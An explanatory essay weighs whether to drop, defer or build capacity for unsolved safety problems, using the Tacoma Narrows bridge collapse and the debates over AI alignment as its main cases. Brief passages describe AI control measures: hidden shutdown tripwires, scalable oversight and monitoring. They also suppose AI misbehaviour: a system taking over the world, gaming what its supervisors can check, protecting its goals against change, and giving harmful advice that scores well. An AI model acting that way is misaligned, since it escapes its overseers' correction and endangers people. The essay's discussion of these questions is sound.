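# Whether to abandon a safety problem that cannot yet be solved or build the capacity to solve it

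## The difference between an unsolved, an unsolvable and an unnecessary problem

A safety problem is the task of preventing a harm that some activity would otherwise cause, such as keeping a bridge standing in wind or keeping a powerful AI system to the purposes of the people who run it. When the stakes are high and nobody yet knows a solution, people disagree about what to do. Some would drop the problem, some would wait for better tools, some would build up the knowledge and institutions that a solution requires, and some would hold back the activity until a solution exists. Most of the writing on this choice concerns advanced AI, but engineers faced it long before, and a bridge is a simpler example.

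In the first week of May 1940, as workmen finished the floor of the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in Washington State, engineers noticed the deck moving up and down in waves. The Washington State Department of Transportation's online *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* describes their response. They contacted the designer, Leon Moisseiff, who admitted that two of his other recent bridges moved in a similar way, though much less. They fitted four hydraulic jacks as shock absorbers, with no noticeable effect. The state's toll bridge authority then hired F. Bert Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to test scale models in a wind tunnel. The bridge opened anyway and began to gallop that night. In October the engineers tied down the side spans with cables, which steadied them but did not help the centre.

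Farquharson finished his study of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge on 2 November, after federal defence research had taken priority. He blamed the solid steel girders along the deck and proposed either cutting holes in them to let the wind through or covering them with curved steel to deflect it. State officials were drafting the contract on 7 November. That morning, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, the deck began to twist, and within about an hour the centre span fell into the water. Ten more days would have given the bridge significant stability against a south wind, and 45 days would have covered both sides.

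Suppose an engineer on the project had said in September 1940, "We can't make this bridge safe." That would have been true, but it would have been no reason to think the bridge would stand. It would also have left open what to do. The engineer could have moved to another project where the work would count for more, waited for someone to work out how wind acts on a flexible deck, helped Farquharson with the models, or asked the authority to close the road.

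### Four claims

"We can't do it" can stand for several claims, and people slide from one to another without noticing:

1. We cannot solve the problem now.
2. Nobody could ever solve it.
3. Working on it now is a poor use of effort.
4. It does not need solving.

If we cannot solve a problem now, we are not ready, meaning that we lack the knowledge, people, tools or time to solve it. We may not have all of these at once. At Tacoma, the engineers had a remedy on paper by 2 November, but the bridge collapsed five days later, so they were never ready. Calling a problem unsolvable is a much stronger claim, because it means that nobody could find and apply a solution, even in principle. Tacoma's problem was solvable all along, since John Roebling had already designed the Brooklyn Bridge, which opened in 1883, to be stable against wind.

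Whether a problem is worth working on depends partly on its tractability, which is how much extra effort raises the chance of a solution. The term comes from a framework for choosing between causes that Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed around 2013. In a later version by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, described on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, tractability is the percentage of a problem solved divided by the percentage increase in resources. An essay on the same forum, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, uses a handier measure, the expected fraction of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Many safety problems are all or nothing, so for them this fraction is a probability. If people have put in effort *E* without success, tractability is the chance that another *E*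 solves the problem. The framework multiplies tractability by importance, the good that a solution would do. If tractability falls to zero, further work has no value, even though the problem is as important as before.

Need is a property of the hazard. A problem needs solving if serious harm follows should it stay unsolved while the dangerous activity goes ahead. The definition makes no mention of anybody's abilities, and that is why none of the other three claims can establish that a problem is unnecessary. Counterexamples are easy to find:

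- The engineers of September 1940 could not yet steady the bridge, and it fell.
- Imagine a gorge whose walls crumble too fast for any foundation to hold. No design will ever work there, and anyone who builds a bridge across it will lose the bridge and the people on it. A proof that the problem is unsolvable would be an excellent reason to run a ferry.
- One more engineer at Tacoma, with no wind tunnel and a theory that treated wind as a minor matter, could have calculated for months to no purpose. The deck would have gone on moving in the meantime.

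The reasonable principle that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do may well excuse an engineer for not making a bridge safe, but it does not excuse anyone for keeping the road across that bridge open.

Showing that a problem is unnecessary takes evidence about the hazard itself: that the activity will never happen, that the harm would be slight, or that another safeguard would catch it. Bridge designers of the 1930s thought they had such evidence. According to WSDOT, the best of them attributed earlier collapses to heavy traffic and poor workmanship, and gave wind little weight. Four months after the Tacoma bridge fell, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, reviewed more than a century of suspension bridge failures and concluded that the profession had forgotten what wind could do. People can therefore also wrongly judge a problem unnecessary without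 first deciding that they can't solve it.

AI researchers do hold some of these claims without the others. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey, presented respondents with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would deliver the literal request, even where the person who made it wanted something else. About 41% called this a very important problem, and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. A majority also thought it harder than other problems in AI (36% "harder", 21% "much harder"). Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. These answers are consistent, since a problem's difficulty can offset its importance when researchers decide what to work on next. The question about value only asked for a comparison, so the answers don't show that respondents thought the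 work worthless. The survey also predates the last few years of progress in AI.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) treats alignment as unsolvable but still needed. He argues that no general method can guarantee that a complex AI system will meet a given target in every situation it may encounter, though narrow, well-specified goals are achievable under restricted conditions. He still considers work towards such targets an important form of risk control. He adds that even a perfect solution would not be enough, because well-behaved systems can do harm through their interactions with each other and with institutions. This is a separate claim from unsolvability, and it does not imply that alignment is unnecessary.

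### "I'm not ready"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), once ignored a problem because he thought it was impossible, and later described how he changed his mind. In the late 1990s he wanted a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, as soon as possible and by any method that worked. He didn't consider how to give it good aims, because he thought it both impossible and useless to deceive such a mind about the right course of action.

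By 2001 Yudkowsky had taken up the question under the name "Friendly AI". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the design features he thought would produce a benevolent AI, one that helps people and does not harm them. Researchers now call this problem alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, or what is good. The definition is ambiguous because a developer may intend something bad. Russell, who suggested the word in 2014, had in mind an AI with good goals that defers to people, whereas MIRI cared about good outcomes however engineers secured them, including by limiting what the AI could do.

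Taking up the question did not at first change Yudkowsky's plans. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalls that in 2001 he treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan and still meant to start writing code as soon as he had funding. His thinking changed in 2002, which he traces in *My Naturalistic Awakening* to a science fiction story he was trying to write, in which a mindless physical effect forced the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Comparing this effect with human intelligence and natural selection led him to the general idea of an optimisation process, something that narrows the future to a small set of possible outcomes just by running. Those outcomes need not be good for people. He re-examined the AI design he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, so far as it was coherent at all, it would have turned everything within reach into generic tools (computers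 with no programs to run, stored energy with no use) and wiped out humanity in the process.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that he knew he had to stop and say "I'm not ready" and "I don't know how to do this yet." He compares his earlier self to someone with clever arguments for stepping on ground that may hold a landmine. He decided that the only rule that would have saved him was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

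Yudkowsky found this hard to say partly because the field recognised only two positions. AI researchers could claim to know how to build a general AI, or they could work on narrow AI because they didn't know how. There was no recognised position for someone who intends to build a general AI, can't yet do so because they don't know X, and is working on X. Yudkowsky challenged readers to name anyone else who said all three at once. Researchers lost status by admitting they were in this position, and he thought this was why people who should have stopped kept going.

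Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, replied under the essay that the middle state was ordinarily called "theoretical AI research" and that a fair share of academics were in it. He was right that people were studying the theory. But theorists do not usually promise to hold off on practical work until the theory is finished, and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* is largely about that promise. The complaint is also dated, since alignment is now an established research field, and Großmann says it has become a practical engineering problem with its own training methods.

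Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, raised a more awkward objection in the same discussion. He argued that someone who tries to solve safety without a concrete AI design will probably miss important things, and will probably finish after somebody else has built the first powerful AI, when the work can no longer change anything. Yudkowsky answered that the problem is pass or fail, however much time anyone has. Both can be right, because if the hazard is as Yudkowsky describes it, it doesn't help to finish second with a safe design or first with an unsafe one. Legg's objection is about whether one person's restraint achieves anything while others carry on, and it doesn't remove the need for a solution.

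The story rests on Yudkowsky's recollection alone, and he admits he is unsure of the order of events. Nobody ever ran the 1997 design, so only argument supports his verdict on it. His account does document how a capable person can work around a safety problem for years without ever having grounds to think it unnecessary.

### Two meanings of "impossible"

In a companion essay, *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky writes that "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof that something cannot happen, given specified axioms, or that "I can't see any way to do that." He says all his own uses had been of the second kind.

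An impossibility proof is evidence about the problem, though it holds only under its assumptions. We understand gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them obeying known physics makes a perpetual motion machine. A proof in 1940 that no deck with Moisseiff's shallow solid girders could survive the winds of the Narrows would have ruled out those girders but left every other design open. Researchers have offered similarly conditional proofs about AI. By contrast, "I can't see any way" only reflects what the speaker knows. A newcomer to a field who searches for a solution and finds none may report that the problem is impossible, but that search would have failed whether the problem was easy or hard.

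Yudkowsky cites his own career as evidence that such impressions fade. In 1998 he told a prospective funder that his AI project would take "a Manhattan Project and thirty years". A year or two later he thought a small organisation could make a start. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he also says the strategy behind the second estimate was entirely wrong. A problem can start to seem easier because someone understands it better or because they have mistaken it for a different one. He also reports that his total workload grew over the years as problems moved from the "impossible" list to the "to do" list.

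The essay argues more firmly that he should not have struck problems off the list just because he could not solve them. In retrospect he calls that logic deranged: "Nature doesn't care what you can't do when It's writing your project requirements". What a safe design must achieve depends on the hazard, not on the designer's abilities. At Tacoma, the wind and the girders determined what a safe bridge had to withstand, however much or little engineers knew about aerodynamics in 1940.

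Yudkowsky says that most people should stick to possible problems, that learning when to lose hope is an important skill, and that anyone who could not bear to lose years of their life on a failed attempt should do something else. He can say this consistently because whether a problem needs solving is a separate question from whether a given person should work on it.

### The responses open to people who are not ready

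Sometimes people who are not ready still have a line of attack, a specific approach that gives some reason to expect progress. They can then do direct work, meaning attempts to solve the problem itself, such as the jacks and tie-down cables at Tacoma. The choice is harder when they have no line of attack, or only poor ones. They then have four possible responses.

Setting the problem aside means spending the effort elsewhere with no plan to return, while waiting means stopping for now because you expect better tools to come from somewhere, and returning when they do. The two can look identical from outside for years, and the difference is whether anybody is watching for those tools so that work can resume.

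Building capacity means working on whatever speeds up later progress: trained people, concepts, instruments, institutions, money, or the power to delay. Work on the Tacoma Narrows bridges built a good deal of capacity, most of it too late for the first bridge. In March 1941, a federal board of engineers reported that the profession little understood aerodynamic forces and needed to test designs on models. Farquharson tested models until 1947 in a laboratory with its own wind tunnel. *Tacoma Narrows Bridges*, from the American Society of Civil Engineers, recounts that leading designers also sat on an advisory board on suspension bridges from 1942 to 1954, and that engineers around the world checked their existing bridges. The tests cost over $88,000, about six times the price of the study that came too late. The replacement bridge opened in October 1950, and WSDOT describes it as 58 times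 more rigid than the first.

Holding back means postponing the dangerous activity until someone solves the safety problem. It is the only one of the four options that prevents the harm while the problem stays unsolved, but it also means going without the activity's benefits, which at Tacoma would have been the toll revenue and the crossing. MIRI now argues for holding back on AI.

These responses can be combined. Holding back gives capacity time to grow, and the state did both in the 1940s. It had a new design by October 1941 and began construction only in 1948, after the tests, though the war no doubt explains part of the delay. A society can also divide the work, so that a few people build capacity while most set the problem aside. Some combinations are much worse than others. In 1940 the authority combined direct work with early efforts to build capacity, but kept the bridge open to toll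 traffic until just before ten o'clock on the morning it fell.

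## The case for setting aside a problem nobody knows how to attack

Able people are scarce, and each can take on only a few hard problems in a working life. Someone with no line of attack can work for years and barely raise the chance of a solution, when they could have spent those years on a problem that was solvable. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees the work that didn't happen. For example, one more engineer at Tacoma in 1940 whose calculations led nowhere would probably have done more good on another bridge.

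Alvin Weinberg, director of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, worried about this loss in *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963), when American spending on research was growing fast. He expected a shortage of competent people to limit science even if money did not. The money spent on high-energy physics concerned him less than the brilliant people it occupied, who could have contributed to other fields. He also suspected that the country was short of doctors partly because the government would support students through a doctorate in biology but not through medical school. Starting too early on a large scale makes the loss worse. Weinberg recalled that the United States launched a big programme on controlled nuclear fusion in 1952 because people thought fusion was much closer than it turned out to be.

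### What makes a problem important

*You And Your Research* (Hamming, 1986) gives the best-known version of the view. In this lecture, Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had spent 30 years at Bell Laboratories, discussed why so few scientists do work that lasts. One reason he gave was that most of them never work on an important problem. At Bell Labs he used to join the chemists for lunch and ask what the important problems in their field were. After a week or so he asked which of these they were working on, and they stopped welcoming him at the table when he eventually asked why, if their work wasn't important, they were doing it.

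Richard Hamming defined an important problem as one that someone has a reasonable attack on, however large or small the consequences of solving it. He said that time travel, teleportation and antigravity were, in one sense, the three outstanding problems in physics, since anyone who solved one of them could have had a Nobel Prize and any sum of money they wanted. But nobody at Bell Labs worked on them in his time, and he said they were not important problems "because we do not have an attack".

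The claim is sensible if "important" means roughly "worth working on now", and the framework of importance and tractability leads to the same answer. In the ordinary sense of the word, the claim would be false, because a cure for a disease is still important when nobody knows where to start.

The immunologist Peter Medawar gave nearly the same advice without redefining "important". In *The Art of the Soluble*, Medawar (1967) wrote that if politics is the art of the possible, "research is surely the art ...". He was answering the writer Arthur Koestler, who had complained that scientists avoid the big, hard questions, according to a review on LibraryThing's page for the book. Medawar argued that good scientists study "the most important problems they think they can solve", because their job is to solve problems and not merely to grapple with them. Taylor (1991) quotes the passage at length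 in *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*. Medawar added that this is why some of the most important problems in biology had not yet reached the agenda of practical research, so he accepted that a problem could be very important while no laboratory was working on it. One of his reasons is that nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond his competence. That may well be true, but it does more to explain why scientists avoid such problems than to show that they should.

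Hamming said that most great scientists keep in mind 10 to 20 important problems (in the ordinary sense of "important") that they are looking for a way to attack, so he was not advising anyone to forget such problems. When a new idea bears on one of them, they drop everything else and pursue it. Keeping these problems in mind takes some effort. For years Hamming spent his Friday afternoons, about a tenth of his working time, on questions such as how computers would change science. He also told a story, which he couldn't vouch for, about a group at Berkeley that had data that would have revealed nuclear fission. In his account, the group was busy building more equipment and hadn't analysed the data, so researchers in Europe discovered fission first.

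In practice, setting such a problem aside is closer to waiting and watching than to giving up. It also leaves room to study why the problem can't be solved, and Hamming noticed that many scientists who did this got an important result. He also thought that finding an attack depends partly on courage. His example was Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who didn't know how to construct good codes. A more timid mathematician might have reported that there was no attack, but Shannon asked how well the average random code would perform. He proved that the average was as good as anyone could want, and concluded that at least one good code must exist.

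### Ripe fields and worthy ends

Hamming was advising individuals, whereas Weinberg wanted to help a government choose between whole fields of science. He proposed two sets of criteria. The internal criteria, which concern how well people do the science, are whether the field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. The external criteria concern why anyone should pursue the field. A field has technological merit if it serves a worthwhile technological end, scientific merit if it illuminates the neighbouring sciences, and social merit if it serves human welfare and values. He thought the external criteria mattered more, but in a sequel a year later he called a good internal rating necessary for large-scale public support.

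A field can do well on one set of criteria and badly on the other. Molecular biology did well on both, and Weinberg wanted it to get as much public money as it could absorb. The behavioural sciences had good researchers and a subject that bore on every part of human life, but he wasn't sure the researchers saw "how to attack the important problems of their sciences". He was content for their budgets to stay tiny until they found a fruitful place to start.

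In *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) credited the great government projects of World War II and after, such as nuclear reactors and bombs, partly to how people chose which problems to work on. He said they had to identify each problem as worth solving and solvable before launching a systematic attack on it. Nearly all his examples are successes, so they can't show how often people wrongly judged a problem unsolvable.

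A safety problem can resemble the behavioural sciences in 1963. Suppose a new industrial process might release a poison and no chemist knows how to contain it. The problem has high social merit, because a solution would save lives. If the country has decided to adopt the process, the problem also has technological merit, because Weinberg held that a society committed to a technological end must support the research needed to achieve it. But the field isn't ripe, so under the condition in his sequel it should not get a large research programme.

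That leaves the question of what to do about the poison. In the same sequel, Weinberg argued that applied research should compete for money with other ways of reaching the same end. His example was population growth in India. With $200 million a year, a planner could fund research into fertility and better contraceptives, or could buy and distribute existing ones. If the research looks unpromising, the money should go to distribution, and the end is still as worthwhile as before. By the same reasoning, when nobody can see how to contain the poison, there is more reason to look at precautions that need no discovery, such as running the process far from any town or not running it.

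These criteria are hard to apply. In *Two Open Letters*, Victor Weisskopf and Weinberg argued over high-energy physics in 1964. Weisskopf, who ran the European physics laboratory CERN, accepted all three external criteria but still thought his field deserved much better marks. Ripeness is also hard to judge. Weinberg thought only experts who knew a field intimately could judge ripeness, but he also observed that panels of such experts invariably ask for more money for their own field. A new safety problem may have no experts, or only people who have already staked their careers on it.

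### The price of becoming ready

Philosophers of science discuss the same choice under the name "pursuit-worthiness". They separate it from the question of whether a theory is true, since a scientist can reasonably work on an idea without believing it. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) propose weighing the expected benefits of pursuing an idea against the resources it is expected to take, including time, money and mental effort. The expected benefit depends on how valuable the possible results are and how likely the work is to produce them.

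In *Sins of inquiry*, a rival to Duerr and Fischer's account, DiMarco and Khalifa (2022) judge research by norms for asking and answering questions, and make scientists' obligations depend on what those scientists are capable of. Duerr and Fischer reply that capability matters only through its effect on cost. If no scientist can yet tackle a question, whether to pursue it depends on the cost of acquiring that ability, which depends partly on whether neighbouring fields have techniques that would help. On this view, someone who says "nobody can do this yet" still has to estimate that cost, which could be modest or prohibitive.

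Duerr and Fischer also reject the philosopher Larry Laudan's suggestion to judge an idea by its recent rate of progress. General relativity would have failed that test for thirty years. After a productive first decade, work on it stagnated from about 1925 to 1955 and drifted out of mainstream physics before reviving. They point out that progress can be slow simply because too few people are working on something. Likewise, a neglected safety problem may have few results only because hardly anybody has tried to solve it.

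However, Duerr and Fischer count only benefits internal to science, which they measure by the qualities of a good theory, such as explanatory power and simplicity. Their ideal judge has no aims beyond those of science and so would give no weight to preventing a disaster. They say that this is an idealisation and that a realistic model of the decision would include much more. When the problem is a hazard, their model omits most of what is at stake.

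### Studying the safety of a machine nobody can build

In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (April 2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Pei Wang argued about whether AI safety should be left until later. Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, which has since become MIRI. Wang, of Temple University, was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer system that works on roughly the same principles as the human mind. Muehlhauser wanted safety research to speed up and capabilities research to slow down, so that safe AGI would come first.

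Wang agreed that safety was important but thought that nobody could work it out in advance. He reasoned from his definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. A system that adapts will form new goals from its experience, and these need not follow from the goals its designers gave it. Its behavior will therefore depend heavily on its upbringing, as a child's does. To make it safer, people will have to control its experience, especially in its early years, and for that they need a theory of how to educate it. Nobody can write such a theory without understanding how the system works, and Wang expected people to learn most of what they need "by interacting with baby AGIs". He concluded that anyone who doesn't know how to build an AGI has no chance of knowing how to make one safe. Even with that knowledge, he expected no guarantee of safety,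 because a system with good goals can still do damage through ignorance in a new situation.

If that is right, safety researchers in 2012 had no way to attack the problem, and could get one only when somebody built what they were worried about. Shane Legg had made a milder version of the same point four years earlier, when he objected to Yudkowsky.

Muehlhauser conceded that Friendly AI "looks impossible right now" and might even be incoherent. But he argued that problems often look that way just before a few key insights make them clearer, and that people who don't know how to make progress sometimes need to "hack away at the edges". He had published a list of open problems in AI safety, and he said most of them don't depend on knowing how to build an AGI. For example, nobody can tell an AGI to do what humans want without knowing what humans want, and philosophers and AI researchers could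 already work on that.

Muehlhauser also disputed the premise about goals. He agreed that the goals a system adopts as means to an end will change with experience. But he expected an advanced system to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. The two stopped after two weeks without agreeing.

Wang's forecast about method has held up fairly well, since engineers developed today's alignment training methods on systems they could train. But the example of human wants shows that "AI safety" covered several problems, and that people knew how to attack only some of them. The argument from education applies only to the problems that depend on how the system learns. It also holds only if the young systems are harmless and what people learn from them still applies to more capable ones. The second condition is doubtful if goals keep changing with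 experience.

A reader who commented under the dialogue noticed a larger gap. Wang's point that it makes no sense to fund the impossible was a reason not to spend more on safety research, but it was no argument against cutting the funds for building AGI. The commenter thought that if raising an AGI is like raising a child, only less predictable, then it sounds like a really bad thing to try. Wang also argued that nobody had the evidence to ask other researchers to slow down. That is a claim about how serious the hazard is, and it would need its own support whether or not anyone could solve the safety problem.

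### Problems that nobody chose

Hamming's three examples are all opportunities, so nobody is worse off if physicists ignore time travel for another century. But once a dangerous activity is under way, a safety problem can cause harm whether or not anyone is working on it. A researcher can choose the problem with the best attack, but the drivers who crossed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge could not choose which problem they were exposed to.

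Hamming began by saying that his talk was about how individuals do research, and when someone asked what management should do, he said that would be a totally different talk. He never claimed to be advising a whole society. His rule also works less well when everyone follows only the first half of it, which is to leave the problem alone. Each researcher may have a good reason to do that, but if none of them keeps the problem in mind, nobody will recognise an attack when it appears. Some attacks will not appear unless someone works towards them, because no other field needs the same ideas.

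Much of the case still holds despite this objection. Most people should not work on a problem they have no idea how to attack, even one that threatens everybody, because they would achieve little and could help solve other safety problems instead. Weinberg's point about scale also holds. The fusion programme of 1952 shows the danger of committing many able people to a field on an optimistic guess that it is ripe, and a frightening hazard makes that mistake more tempting. But even Weinberg did not propose eliminating support for the behavioural sciences. A small budget is reasonable for a high-stakes problem that nobody knows how to attack, as long as somebody reviews it. Penn and Bauer argue that support for any scientific project should change over time in this way, rather than rest on a single verdict about its worth.

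The case for setting aside such a problem is only about where to put research effort, so a society that takes its researchers off a hazard still has to limit the dangerous activity, find some other protection, or accept the harm.

Setting a problem aside also depends on someone continuing to look for a way to attack it, which is less likely to happen by itself when the problem is a hazard. A scientist with a stock of 20 problems has a motive to keep looking, since whoever finds a way to attack one gets the result and the credit. A hazard outside every established field may have nobody with that motive, and then a society that sets the problem aside has to pay someone to keep looking.

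## The case for waiting for better tools

People who argue for waiting accept that the problem needs solving, but they think researchers with better tools will later solve it so much more easily that most of today's effort will be wasted.

Suppose a safety problem would take 100 researcher-years with today's methods and only 10 with the methods of 2040. A team that puts in 20 researcher-years now does a fifth of the job but saves its successors only two researcher-years, a net loss of 18 that could have gone to something more useful. If the harm is due in 2035, however, the better methods will come too late, and only work with the older methods can help. The philosopher Toby Ord has analysed in general terms when such labour is most useful. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell made the argument for waiting in the case of AI safety.

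### Facebook before the Internet

*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records a call on 10 May 2011 between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, and the emails that followed. Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype, supported the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). He wanted it to develop safety tools such as "tripwires", automatic mechanisms, hidden from an AGI, that would shut it down if it departed from expected behaviour. He admitted that the value of these tools was hard to judge because nobody knew how long it would be before they were needed. Karnofsky said that this was exactly his issue, and compared the work to designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet, or even before computers existed.

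He also expected better tools because he thought that in any given field, including the study of intelligence, a person working with a computer would surpass unaided humans before a computer did so alone. He therefore saw a good chance that researchers would have new tools for thinking about AI before anyone had AGI, and that these tools would make the institute's work moot. In June he went further, saying that a team with such tools could take up the institute's questions and quickly find everything the institute had found "and far more". The same team might instead use its advantage to take over the world and stop everyone else's AI projects, which would also make the work moot, though in an undesirable way.

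Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were such vague terms that they might not apply to what actually happened. There might be no bomb, or it might be so unfamiliar that the usual steps for defusing it would set it off. This is a harsher criticism than Karnofsky's point about tools, because work based on a mistaken picture of the hazard may be useless or even harmful, while work that later tools can easily repeat still has a little value.

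Tallinn granted that new tools might arrive first. But he put the probability of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared it to having a terminal disease. He thought that even if 2011 was not the ideal time to build safety tools, doing nothing was much worse. The comparison assumes that an early search has some chance of finding something, which Karnofsky and Amodei doubted. Tallinn was right, however, that a bad time to start can still be the best time available. Waiting is justified only if there is reason to think a better time will come before the harm does.

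### A tool that only gives advice

In a long 2012 critique of the institute, Karnofsky described what the better tool might look like. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. In his account, an AI first calculates which action would best achieve some aim. It then either carries out that action, which makes it an "agent", or explains it to a person, which makes it a "tool". Programmers can usually separate these steps, so they could leave out the execution. He expected an AGI of this kind to have no motive to mislead anyone. People could inspect its reasoning and use the AGI to test goals safely before giving them to an agent. He thought it could help so much in thinking about safety that any previous theory of Friendly AI would be moot.

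Yudkowsky replied the same year that a safe tool and a safe agent would need much the same research. An AI that gives good advice has to model the world, identify its user within that model, choose among plans and explain its choice, and the design can go wrong at any of these points. He conceded that designers would avoid one part of the problem if the AI never rewrote its own code, but people would still have to solve the rest before they had the tool that was supposed to do it for them.

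He also argued that advice alone can be dangerous. If designers reward a system for plans that people will accept and that score well, it may find plans that score well for terrible reasons. People may also be unable to check the advice. If the system recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, its users may have no way to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. They would then have to trust the answer or do without it.

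Neither of them described how AI would actually develop. Engineers built today's strongest AI systems by training large neural networks, whose inner workings nobody wrote line by line, so there was no separate execution step to leave out. Companies also built agents, despite the attractions of tools. But they did so with little help from the theory that Yudkowsky's institute was developing in 2012, so Karnofsky and Amodei had reason to doubt its relevance.

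Karnofsky himself changed his mind about the risks of advanced AI. He put them first on his list in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) and gave his reasons at length in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to lead. In 2012 he had taken the lack of expert support for MIRI as a sign that experts had a strong counterargument, probably the distinction between tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. By June 2014 he guessed that so few people were working on the risk in spite of a reasonable chance that action would help, rather than out of "justified confidence that action is not needed now". When Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*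 brought the subject wide attention later that year, Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools.

He also had technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for successful behaviour, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. It also seemed extremely hard to see how a system trained this way, or by deep learning generally, reached its answers. He had also changed his view of how soon AI might transform the world. He described his reasons for changing his mind as "far from conclusive" and did not call the tool approach hopeless. But the plan to wait had depended on a transparent and obedient tool, and he now saw a greater risk that nobody could build one.

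### Handing the research to AI

The argument for waiting is stronger now than in 2011, because many of the tools exist. Every major AI company plans to use AI to figure out how to make very powerful AI safe, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (2026). The companies already do safety work on their present models, but they are leaving for later the hardest problem, how to supervise systems more capable than any human supervisor.

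Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute before he co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the AI companies' plans as variations on the same combination of three methods. The companies train a model towards generally good conduct, which they call character training. They use "scalable oversight", in which models help to judge work that people can't judge unaided. They also monitor their models closely to catch bad behaviour and train it out.

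If this works, each model helps supervise the training of a stronger one, and good conduct carries over from one model to the next. Irving pointed out that a perfect superintelligence could probably supervise its own training from the beginning, perhaps even with today's algorithms. But developers have to use a weaker, less reliable model to guide a stronger one.

Irving thinks the plans could work. Models learn from human writing that traits tend to go together, and he cited research at OpenAI in which training on good behaviour in some areas improved behaviour in others. A model that starts out good enough might also correct small errors in its successors' training, so that each generation comes closer to what its developers wanted. The developers would then not need to specify their goals exactly. Irving thinks this is the only hope, because he does not expect anyone to be able to specify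 them that precisely in time.

He finds no strong argument that the mixture will hold all the way to superintelligence. All the companies' evidence comes from models below that level, where people can still recognise much of the bad work. He expects a shift when models pass their supervisors, and he doubts that good behaviour will carry over by itself. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions. When they then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horrible racist poems. He also gave an example from the board game Go, where a program that trains for long enough against one weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. A superhuman model might similarly learn whatever behaviour its human supervisors fail to catch.

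The interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that more capable models would generalise better than Sparrow did. Irving thought that might be so but did not want to rely on it. He recalled that Amodei had argued in 2018 or 2019, when both were at OpenAI, that good behaviour would carry over as models grew. They disagreed then, and the question is still open because the systems needed to settle it don't exist yet. Irving's best guess is that they will exist within two or three years, though he allows that it could take ten or twenty.

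Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, is not much calmer. He told Robert Wiblin, another host of the podcast, that humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but he thinks the odds of it going well are roughly even.

### What the new tools have done

Karnofsky's forecast that people would get far better tools for thinking before they got superintelligence has come true most clearly in mathematics. In August 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had solved ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, for under $2,000 each. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases, and estimated that the computing for each result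 cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, wrote in December that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. Only a few years earlier, people had mocked the leading models because they could not reliably multiply numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of them all, was among the problems to fall, on 20 November, to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic working with the company's internal models. A mathematician who spent the 2010s failing to solve one of these problems might reasonably wish they had waited.

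Still, the new tools relied on a good deal of earlier mathematicians' work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports that a favourite technique of his, and two papers that relied on it, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A proof-finding system can also do little with a problem until someone has made it precise, and other people had already done that duller work. Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions, some of them ambiguous, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom built a public list of them and worked out the most sensible version of each.

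The tools have made less difference to AI research as a whole. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. Google was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more impressed the next month. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Things may have changed in between, or AI may greatly help with some parts of the work while other parts limit the overall speed. The October finding is better evidence because it came from an assessment of that question, but it could soon be out of date.

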